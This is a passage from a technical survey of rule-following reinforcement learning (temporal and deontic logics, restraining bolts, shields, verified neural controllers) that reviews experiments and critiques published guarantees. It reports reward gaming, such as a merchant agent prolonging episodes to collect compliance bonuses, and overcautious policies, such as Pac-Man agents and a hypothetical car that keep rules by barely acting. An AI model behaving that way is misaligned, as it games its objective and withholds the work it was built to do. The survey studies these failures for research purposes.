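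Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less. They note that the obvious alternative, the average penalty per step, would assign no penalty to any temporary violation. Their method also scales badly because each additional rule doubles the number of keep-or-suspend combinations at every step.

They also compare their approach with earlier work on partial satisfaction, which measures how close a run comes to an accepting state. They think this measure suits motion planning better than conflicts between rules. For example, distance can show that a cart one square from its shelf has nearly finished its route, but it can't be used to compare a wet floor with a late order.

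### Duties after a breach

Some rules apply only once another rule has been broken. For example, the cart must stay off the wet floor, but if it does drive there, it must sound its horn. The obvious LTL formula is

G ¬wet ∧ G (wet → horn)

If the cart never touches the wet floor, the horn rule is true whether or not the cart sounds its horn. If it touches the wet floor even once, G ¬wet is false for the whole run, and sounding the horn cannot change that. The formula is therefore equivalent to G ¬wet alone and imposes no separate duty to sound the horn. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, raise this problem for learning methods that combine all the rules in one LTL formula.

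PCTL can keep the horn rule alive by tolerating some breaches:

P≥0.95[G ¬wet] ∧ P≥1[G (wet → horn)]

The horn rule now matters in the runs, up to 5% of them, in which the cart drives on the wet floor. But the formula allows those runs, so a cart rewarded for finishing quickly could learn to drive on the wet floor in as many as 5% of runs to save time.

Deontic logics, the logics of obligation, separate what ought to happen from what does happen. "The cart ought to stay off the wet floor" can remain true while the cart is on it. One common approach ranks outcomes. For example, staying off the wet floor might rank first, crossing it with the horn sounding second, and crossing it silently last. The cart ought to do whatever it does in the best outcomes still possible, so once it is on the wet floor, it ought to sound the horn. Philosophers call an obligation that applies when another has been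 violated a contrary-to-duty obligation.

Kasenberg and Scheutz note that in standard deontic logic, two obligations that cannot both be met imply that *everything* is obligatory. Logicians know several ways to block this inference, but each requires giving up a principle that had seemed self-evident, such as "ought implies can".

### Obligations with PCTL inside

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a deontic logic whose obligations contain PCTL formulas. An agent ought to see to it that a formula holds if the formula is true under the policy with the highest expected reward. To check a contrary-to-duty obligation, they force the agent to break its original duty and then evaluate the new obligation from the resulting state, whereas in LTL the breach would make the whole formula false. One of their examples is a robot that ought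 to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet isn't full, ought to place an order next.

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) moves from checking a policy to finding one. The agent must pursue a mission, expressed as a reward, without violating an obligation of the form P≥λ[Φ U Ψ]. The algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the formula and goes through the states one at a time. For each action in a state, it calculates the probability of satisfying Φ U Ψ if the agent takes that action now and follows the current policy afterwards. It rules out actions whose probability is below λ, then switches to the most valuable remaining action if that improves the expected reward.

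On a model with four states, the algorithm raised the expected reward from 69.98 to 71.05, the best possible. On the six-square robot grid that Kwiatkowska and Parker used, it got stuck at 26.03, well below the optimum of 78.71. Occasional random choices helped it escape. With a stricter formula, requiring the robot to reach a goal without touching a hazard with probability at least 0.85, the best setting found the optimum in 42 of 100 runs. These results are weak, given that the problems are small enough to solve by trying every policy.

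Makarova and Abbas prove that without random choices the algorithm reaches a local optimum and never violates the formula on the way, but the proof has a gap. Suppose the cart gets from the dock to the aisle with probability 0.5 and otherwise gets stuck. From the aisle, careful driving reaches the charger with probability 0.9, while fast driving does so with probability 0.5 and earns more. If λ is 0.4, careful driving satisfies the rule at the dock, where the chance of success is 0.45. In the aisle, the algorithm switches to fast driving because 0.5 is above 0.4, but this lowers the chance from the dock to 0.25, which is below λ. Shields with a fixed cut-off for each action fail for the same reason.

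The deontic logic gives the constraint its meaning, but the algorithm uses only the PCTL formula. Makarova and Abbas say they do not yet handle conflicting norms, and in the wet-floor case their algorithm would have no policy to start from.

### A theorem prover as supervisor

The normative supervisor of Neufeld and colleagues reasons about obligations while the agent acts. A program translates the current state and the rules into a *defeasible* deontic logic, in which one rule can override another, and a theorem prover determines which actions comply. If none does, the supervisor looks for the least bad action. If the cart's owner wrote that medicine orders override the wet-floor rule, the supervisor would let the cart cross a wet floor for medicine but not for stationery. Such exceptions are common in law, and a written override is easier to inspect than a numerical weight.

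Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses the supervisor during training to decide when to punish the agent. The agent learns to avoid violations and to perform its ordinary task as separate objectives, and Neufeld reports that the method works whatever the size of the punishment.

The main criticism comes from Neufeld's own later work. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) object that the method takes a lot of computation, because a complex algorithm has to run every time the agent enters a new state during training. They add that it neglects norms about time, which would include the deadline in the wet-floor example.

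### Restraining bolts

In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018), the agent earns an extra reward whenever its run so far satisfies a formula. Each formula has its own reward, so an impossible rule doesn't cancel the others, and the agent conforms "as much as possible". The authority that imposes the rules can use different features of the world from those the agent uses for its own task. A warehouse owner could therefore restrain a cart whose manufacturer didn't know the warehouse's rules.

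Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan show that rewarding compliance can backfire when a rule is conditional. Their agent is a merchant who collects wood and ore to sell at a market. The rule "at a tree, don't take wood" holds at every step the merchant spends away from trees, so the merchant earns the bonus r just for staying in the game.

In a small example with γ = 0.9, taking the wood brings 50 points immediately and 100 more at the market six steps later. The bonus must therefore exceed 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶, or about 103, to make the merchant leave the wood. But with any bonus above about 60, the merchant does better by prolonging the episode, staying among the bandits and repeatedly failing to escape, so no bonus can prevent both behaviours.

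The remedy is to punish violations instead of rewarding compliance. Each formula describes a breach, such as "at some point the merchant is at a tree and takes wood", and after each breach the program resets the automaton to detect the next one. This also handles duties that arise after a breach, because each duty has its own penalty. In one test, the penalty was 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to surrender the goods when attacked there. The merchant had to pass through one such area, where it gave up its goods, and then avoided a second one even though the route through it offered more resources. Without the reset, the merchant would have had no reason to avoid the second area.

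The designers found these penalties by trial and error. In 2025, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan replaced this step with a calculation in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning). The designer only ranks the rules. An algorithm computes the policies that are best for some choice of penalties, and a linear program then finds the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking. Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy optimal under these penalties minimises the discounted number of breaches of the top-ranked rule first, then of the next, and so on.

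In one example, a merchant must reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, avoid dangerous areas, but every road to the market passes through a dangerous area. Given only the rule about danger, the merchant circles near home until time runs out. Given both rules, it crosses one of the two dangerous areas, avoids the other and arrives on time.

The computed penalties were 15.5 for being late and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though being on time is the more important rule. This is probably because the merchant already has an incentive to reach the market, while the resources beyond the second dangerous area give it an incentive to enter that area. A designer therefore can't reliably set penalties by giving the most important rule the largest number. The calculation took about two and a half hours for this small map, and in the worst case the time grows exponentially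 with the number of states.

### The car that never leaves the garage

A serious flaw of a strict ranking is that even a tiny difference in the risk of breaking the top rule overrides every lower rule. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose top rule is to avoid collisions. If the risk of a collision is one in a million on the road and zero in the garage, the car stays in the garage whatever its other rules require.

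They propose a softer ranking. Their search tries many combinations of penalties, trains agents with each and scores the results by

(share of the maximum reward) + Σ b^rank · (share of possible breaches avoided)

with b = 10, where more important rules have higher ranks. Suppose one policy breaks a rule of rank 2 one percentage point more often than another policy, but breaks a rule of rank 1 twenty points less often. It loses 100 × 0.01 = 1 and gains 10 × 0.2 = 2, so it wins. A very large b brings back the strict ranking. In one of their tests, raising b barely improved compliance with the more important rule and made compliance with the other much worse.

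The experiments use Pac-Man with two conflicting rules. Pac-Man must never eat a ghost, but must eat one before the score reaches 100, and the second rule has priority. A third rule requires Pac-Man to pause for a turn after eating a ghost. The learners are PPO and a deep Q-network (DQN).

| Rules | Learner | Breaches of "eat one by 100 points" per game | Breaches of "eat no ghosts" per game | Games won |
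|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PPO | 0.73 | 3.64 | 85% |
| Both | PPO | 0.04 | 1.03 | 82% |
| Both | DQN | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18% |
| Both, and pause | PPO | 0.03 | 1.10 | 90% |

PPO resolved the conflict as intended, by eating about one ghost per game. It also learned to pause after a breach, and failed to do so only about once in 300 games. The DQN agents broke neither rule in at least half of their games, since their two breach rates add up to only 0.5. That is possible only if the score never reaches 100, so these agents kept the rules by hardly playing, like the car in the garage.

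Neufeld and colleagues also compare their agents with two methods from 2025 that use a logic-based planner to correct a learned policy. When the only rule was not to eat ghosts, their agents broke it less than 0.01 times per game, compared with 0.06 and 0.19 for the other two methods. When the rule allowed eating blue ghosts, the better of those two did about as well as their agents. They leave driving, which has many more rules, to future work.

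### What would settle the choice

These experiments test whether an agent follows the priorities its designer chose, but not whether those priorities are right. To find that out, researchers need people's judgements about particular conflicts, collected before anyone trains an agent. Traffic law would be a good source because it has explicit priorities (a police officer's signal overrides a traffic light), duties after a breach (such as stopping after a collision), and court rulings on hard cases.

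Safety officers could say whether they would rather have the cart spend three steps on a wet floor or be delayed by 5, 20 or 500 steps. If a single set of weights reproduced their answers, weights would be enough. If they refused the wet floor however long the delay, they would be applying a strict ranking. If their answers depended on whether the cart could have avoided the conflict by leaving earlier, a sum of penalties for wet and late steps would not fully capture their preferences, and the rules would need conditions about how the conflict arose.

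A second experiment would test whether penalties still work in new surroundings. Researchers could compute the penalties for one map, use them to train agents on fifty others, and count the breaches that the ranking should have prevented. If there were many breaches, designers would have to specify the ranking and recompute the penalties for every new warehouse, which would be feasible only if recomputing them took much less processing.

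## Whether the methods work in large and continuous state spaces

Calculating the merchant's penalties took hours on one small map. A real cart has far more states, because its position, speed and battery charge are real numbers, and no table can list every combination. Dividing each quantity into intervals makes the list finite, but it quickly grows too long as variables are added. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that researchers often use for tests, has 37 state variables, and splitting each into just two intervals gives 2³⁷ cells, or about 137 billion.

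Neural networks avoid storing a table entry for every state by calculating a value or an action directly from the state. For LTL, the network has to handle every combination of a physical state and an automaton state, and an untrained agent may never make enough progress to earn a reward. A PCTL shield needs a value for the lowest achievable risk in every state. In dL, the safety proof doesn't depend on the size of the network, but an expert has to model the motion of everything that could cause an accident.

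### Guarantees that depend on tables

The usual proof that Q-learning converges no longer applies when a neural network replaces the table, because an update to the weights also changes the estimates for many other states, whereas an update to a table changes only one entry. The network's estimates may never converge.

The LTL reward designs also lose the guarantee that some setting of ζ and γ below 1 always ranks the best policy first. The thresholds for ζ and γ depend on the gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. With continuous states or actions there are infinitely many policies, and this gap can shrink to zero, so such a setting may not exist.

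The risk-budget shields for PCTL lose their guarantee if a network underestimates the lowest achievable risk. The dL safety theorem still holds for any learner, but it requires exact positions and speeds, which a camera doesn't provide.

### A network for each automaton state

The best-known result of Hasanbeig and colleagues, opening the first door in *Montezuma's Revenge*, used a table of values, so it doesn't show whether the method works with neural networks. For continuous states, they train a separate network for each automaton state. Training starts with the accepting states and works backwards, so that the value of finishing the task reaches the earlier stages.

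One test of this method used a satellite map of a Martian canyon, about 457 by 323 km. A simulated rover lands at a random safe place and must visit a low-risk site with signs of water, then a riskier one, while avoiding steep slopes. After training on 7,168 recorded moves, it succeeded in 99% of 100 trials. A method that divides the map into cells during exploration needed 27,886 moves to reach 99% with fine cells and never succeeded with the coarsest ones.

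*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logics*, by Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, extends the idea to continuous actions. It gives each automaton state one network that chooses actions and another that evaluates them, and compares this method with DDPG, the same learning algorithm without the automaton.

| Task | DDPG alone | With the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole and stay in one of two zones | 100% | 100% |
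| Balance a pole and keep visiting both zones | 0% | 100% |
| Mars canyon, two sites in order | 21.4% | 98.8% |
| Mars crater, 12 checkpoints in order | 0% | 100% |

The second task was almost impossible for the baseline, because an agent without memory can't tell which zone to visit next. A fairer baseline would give the automaton's state to a single network. Hasanbeig and colleagues had tried that in the earlier work and found that it performed poorly. However, the method with differentiable simulators, described next, uses one policy for all automaton states and learns well.

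These success rates also don't show how close the policies are to optimal, and Hasanbeig and colleagues say they don't measure this.

Training separate networks is slow when formulas are long. The canyon task needed four pairs and five hours of training, while the crater task needed 13 pairs and two days. The networks also work for only one formula, so a new task requires new training. Jackermeier and Abate address this with DeepLTL (2025), which trains a single policy to follow many different formulas.

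### Gradients from a differentiable simulator

Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s must stop in a parking area between 10 and 20 m ahead, without touching the grass beyond it. It succeeds if it brakes at between 2.5 and 5 m/s². At 2.4 m/s² it slides onto the grass, and an ordinary LTL reward gives little indication that braking slightly harder would have worked.

Bozkurt and colleagues make the reward smooth in their work on differentiable simulators. Each label has the form g(s) > 0, where g might be the distance from the edge of the grass. Instead of treating the label as true or false, they give it the probability

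1 / (1 + e^−g(s))

The automaton is then in several states at once, each with some probability, and the reward depends on the total probability of the accepting states. A differentiable simulator can calculate how a small change in each action would change this reward, so the car learns to brake harder.

The experiments compare two algorithms that use these gradients, SHAC and AHAC, with the standard learners PPO and SAC. In one task, a cart has to move the tip of a pole to a low position and later a high one, while staying below a speed limit and repeatedly returning to the middle of the track. The automaton has three states with 64 transitions each, and only one transition earns a reward. The gradient methods reached a return above 0.8 within 20 million steps. After 100 million steps, SAC had learned nothing useful in any of its five runs, and PPO had failed in one.

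The simulated robots Hopper, Cheetah and Ant had to stay upright, speed up and then stop. On Hopper, PPO needed 100 million steps to converge, compared with 20 million for the gradient methods. On Cheetah and Ant, PPO learned worse policies than the gradient methods did.

Two further tests suggest that the smooth rewards are what helps with complicated formulas. SHAC and AHAC did much worse with ordinary LTL rewards, mostly worse than PPO and SAC. With simpler formulas, all four algorithms learned nearly perfect policies on every robot. But the method needs a simulator whose equations can be differentiated, so it can't learn directly from a real warehouse floor.

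Bozkurt and colleagues also state a limit on the difference between the smooth return and the ordinary one, but that limit is too low. Suppose the cart must visit a shelf again and again but parks elsewhere forever, and the smooth label gives it a probability of 0.001 of being at the shelf. The ordinary return is 0. With the discount factors 0.99 and 0.99999 from the earlier experiments, the smooth return is

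(0.01 × 0.001) / (0.01 × 0.001 + 0.00001 × 0.999) ≈ 0.5

The published formula allows a difference of at most 0.09. The problem arises because a tiny probability at every step adds up over an infinite run. The paper says in a footnote that the formula keeps its meaning only if label probabilities become exactly 0 or 1 beyond some distance. It relies on the computer's rounding to achieve this, but rounding gives exactly 0 or 1 only far from the boundary.

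### Learning without an automaton

Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, replace the automaton with a second neural network. This predictor estimates the probability that the agent will complete the task, based on the full history so far. It learns from finished runs, each marked as a success or a failure from some point onwards. The network that chooses actions receives the current state and the predictor's internal features, which it uses as memory.

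One test used a simulated four-legged robot that had to visit blue and purple landmarks repeatedly, follow each visit to an orange landmark with one to a yellow landmark, and avoid a red landmark and another moving robot. The agent earned a point each time it completed the task, which then restarted. The baselines, CyclER and LCER, both have access to the automaton's state.

| Method | Average reward, five runs |
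|---|---|
| Actor-Predictor | 0.0905 ± 0.0027 |
| CyclER | 0.0724 ± 0.0216 |
| LCER | 0.0566 ± 0.0328 |

Actor-Predictor's lead over CyclER is smaller than the variation in CyclER's results. It was also the slowest to converge, because it has to discover the task structure that the other two methods are given.

The second test was a counting task that no finite automaton can express. On a 10 × 10 grid, the agent must complete errand *a* some number of times and then errand *b* the same number of times. CyclER needs an automaton, so the researchers capped the count at 15, which still required 137 states. Actor-Predictor learned to do nine of each errand in four of its five runs and one of each in the fifth. Its average reward was 7.37, compared with 2.0 for CyclER and about 1.0 for PPO and GRPO, two learners without a predictor.

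That result depended on more than the predictor. Unlike the baselines, Actor-Predictor also gives exponentially greater weight to runs with high rewards, and without this weighting its average reward was only 1.0. With a Transformer or an LSTM in place of Mamba, the architecture in the main experiments, the average reward was at most 0.2.

Brozovich and colleagues prove that an accurate predictor can replace the automaton. The proof assumes that the predictor's error is at most ε and that, in the same physical state, any two automaton states have success probabilities more than 4ε apart. The second assumption is strong. A cart halfway between shelves A and B may be equally likely to finish its round whichever shelf is due next, even though it has to drive in opposite directions in the two cases. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.01 allows at most 25 automaton states, and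 the 137-state automaton would need an ε below about 0.002.

In practice, the features contain more information than this one probability. A simple classifier could recover the true automaton state from them with more than 99% accuracy on two robot tasks and 94% on the counting task.

The features also carry over to other formulas. The researchers trained a predictor on one robot task, froze it, and trained a new action network on another task with an additional moving obstacle. The average reward was 0.098, compared with 0.108 when they trained both networks on the new task from scratch.

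### Testing actions in a learned simulator

An Atari 2600 console has 128 bytes of memory, which allows about 10³⁰⁸ different states, so a program can't calculate the lowest achievable risk for each of them. An earlier shield, bounded prescience shielding, instead searches ahead in a copy of the game. In the worst case it has to try every sequence of actions, which means about 1.9 million sequences when there are 18 actions and it looks five steps ahead.

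Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, use a learned simulator instead. The rule is a PCTL formula with a time limit:

P≥0.9[G≤30 safe]

The definition of safety depends on the game. In Seaquest, for example, the player's submarine must not be hit or run out of oxygen. A neural network called a world model learns from the screen images to predict what happens next. Before each action, the shield uses this model to simulate 512 possible futures in which the agent takes that action and then follows its usual policy for 15 steps. Another network, the safety critic, estimates the danger up to step 30. The shield allows the action if at least 99% of these futures are safe, a threshold that includes a margin of 0.09 for errors. Otherwise, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations takes over.

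The 2023 paper's guarantee holds only if the simulator is perfect. With the simulator the agent learned, violations fell from 11,726 to 8,579 in Assault and from 15,697 to 4,889 in Seaquest. The best score rose in Assault but fell from 11,400 to 7,040 in Seaquest.

A longer paper, *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023), extends the theory to learned simulators. For a total error of 0.09 over 30 steps, the simulator's predicted probabilities of the next states may be off by at most 0.003 in every state. Even then, by the paper's formula, each check using 512 samples has a confidence of only about 75%.

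Collecting enough data for such accuracy would also be difficult. On a grid with four actions and four possible next squares, their formula calls for about 10 million tries of each action in each square to reach an error of 0.003 with 90% confidence. Each Atari agent trained for only 10 million steps in total. The theorems explain what the shield is meant to achieve, but they don't guarantee that these agents achieve it.

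The experiments compare three versions of the learner DreamerV3: one without a shield, one with an adjustable penalty for violations, and one with the shield.

| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, penalty | Violations, shield | Best score, no shield | Best score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
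| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shield reduced violations by 97% in Kung-Fu Master but by only 21% in the racing game Enduro, where two older learners without a shield had fewer violations than the shielded one. If the crashes in Enduro were spread evenly, the chance of one within 30 steps would be about 33%, more than three times the permitted 10%, though the chance would be lower if crashes came in clusters. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

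The higher scores probably reflect the choice of games. In Seaquest, a submarine that avoids being hit also survives longer and earns more points. A cart that slows down near people would gain no such advantage.

The world model, the safety critic and the backup policy all learn from experience, so the agent has little protection early in training. An engineer who already has a safe fallback, such as braking, can use it as the backup policy, but the world model and safety critic still have to learn from violations.

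Continuous states are also difficult for the theory because an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so it can't count what happens there. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) extends the probabilistic guarantees to continuous states and actions.

### Proofs for agents that see only images

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) combines a dL monitor with a camera. An object detector finds the positions of the objects that matter for safety, and the monitor uses them to check whether the agent's proposed action is safe. If it isn't, a randomly chosen safe action replaces it. The agent, trained with PPO, sees the whole image, so it can also learn about rewarding objects that the detector ignores.

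In these simple simulations, the detector needs only one picture of each object and one background image. The researchers generate training images by pasting the objects onto the background in different places and orientations.

The safety theorem assumes that every detected position is within a known distance of the true one, and the proof adds a matching margin to the required gap. If the detected positions of the vehicle and the obstacle can each be off by 0.5 m, the measured gap can be off by 1 m, so the train in the earlier example would need 41.75 m instead of 40.75 m to accelerate safely.

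Hunt and colleagues tested their agent on four simulated tasks, including cruise control and finding a goal among hazards, and it never entered an unsafe state. The tests included environments where the highest-reward policy was unsafe, which are harder than games where staying safe also improves the score.

They call their assumptions mild, but the one about the detector must hold for every relevant object in every image. A detector that overlooks a person in one image out of 10,000 will do so about 100 times in a million images. One miss may do no harm if the detector finds the person in the next image, but the theorem no longer applies. Their second theorem states that if a learner converges to the best policy, the guarded version converges to the best safe policy, but it is hard to establish that a neural network converges to the best policy.

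### Checking a neural controller in advance

A monitor that corrects a network while it drives needs a safe action to fall back on. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) instead check the network beforehand by searching for a state that satisfies the proof's loop invariant but in which the network would choose an action the monitor forbids. If no such state exists, the network can run without a monitor, and the proof covers trips of any length.

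Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the idea with a car that chooses its speed v directly and must stay at a positive position p. If it decides at least every T seconds, the network must satisfy

p > 0 → p + Tv > 0

Suppose T is half a second and the network calculates v = 1 − 3p. At p = 0.5 the car moves to 0.25, which is safe. At p = 2 the network gives v = −5 and the car ends up at −0.5, which is unsafe. The search would find this error even if training never took the car beyond p = 1, whereas ordinary tests in the same range as training would miss it.

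Real controllers lead to more complicated formulas, with products of variables and many "and" and "or" conditions. Standard neural network verifiers can't handle these, so the researchers built NCubeV, which can. Verification takes a lot of computation, but it runs before the car drives.

Prebet and colleagues applied the method to single-lane highway driving, with another car ahead or behind. Their dL proof allows the reaction time and braking power to vary within limits. They then examined two networks trained in a widely available highway simulator and found many counterexamples. They also found that the simulator didn't match the written specification of the task. A network can therefore perform well in its simulator and still be unsafe under the written specification.

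The verification replaces the monitor, but it still relies on a correct model and correct measurements.

### When the labels are wrong

All three approaches need a way to recognise stairs, people and chargers. In the Atari experiments, the labels come from the true state of the game, so the results don't show how recognition errors would affect the shield. A few calculations suggest that the effects of such errors differ between the logics.

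With LTL, a single detection error can permanently change the automaton's state. Suppose a camera wrongly detects stairs in one image out of 1,000, independently of the other images. After 1,000 steps, there is a 63% chance that the automaton has moved to "broken", where it stays, although the cart has not broken the rule. If the camera misses real stairs, the automaton continues as if the cart had kept the rule. A designer could store a probability for each automaton state, as Bozkurt and colleagues do, but those probabilities would have to reflect the camera's reliability, whereas theirs depend only on how close the state is to a boundary.

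For PCTL, missed violations make the estimated risk too low. If the true risk is 0.12 and the labels miss a fifth of the accidents, the learned risk is about 0.096, so the agent appears to respect a limit of 0.1. More training data with the same fault would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be too low.

In dL, a position error within the assumed limit doesn't affect safety, but the system has to keep some extra distance from objects. An object that the detector misses altogether can affect safety, because no margin around the detected objects can allow for it.

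### A benchmark for all three logics

Results from Martian maps, Atari games and highway traffic aren't directly comparable. Researchers could test the methods on the same task, a simulated warehouse cart that uses a camera and has to follow the five rules introduced at the beginning. Every method would use the same learning algorithm, object detector and number of training steps. Comparing them with an agent trained on hand-designed rewards would show whether the logic helps at all.

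Researchers should score each rule separately, since no single logic expresses them all. They should also record accidents during and after training, the reward, the computing time, and the hours people spend on formulas, labels, models and proofs.

They could then repeat the test with more people in the warehouse, weaker brakes than the model assumes, and a detector that misses objects at a known rate. If the dL shield prevented accidents only when its model was exact, a learned PCTL shield might be the better choice for an unfamiliar warehouse. If the learned shield caused many accidents before it became useful, it would be easier to justify spending time on a proof.

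Such a benchmark needs many more test runs than most of the experiments above. Reliably distinguishing an accident probability of 0.001 per run from one of 0.002 would take about 24,000 runs per method after training. Training should also be repeated with different random seeds, because a method can produce one good agent by chance.
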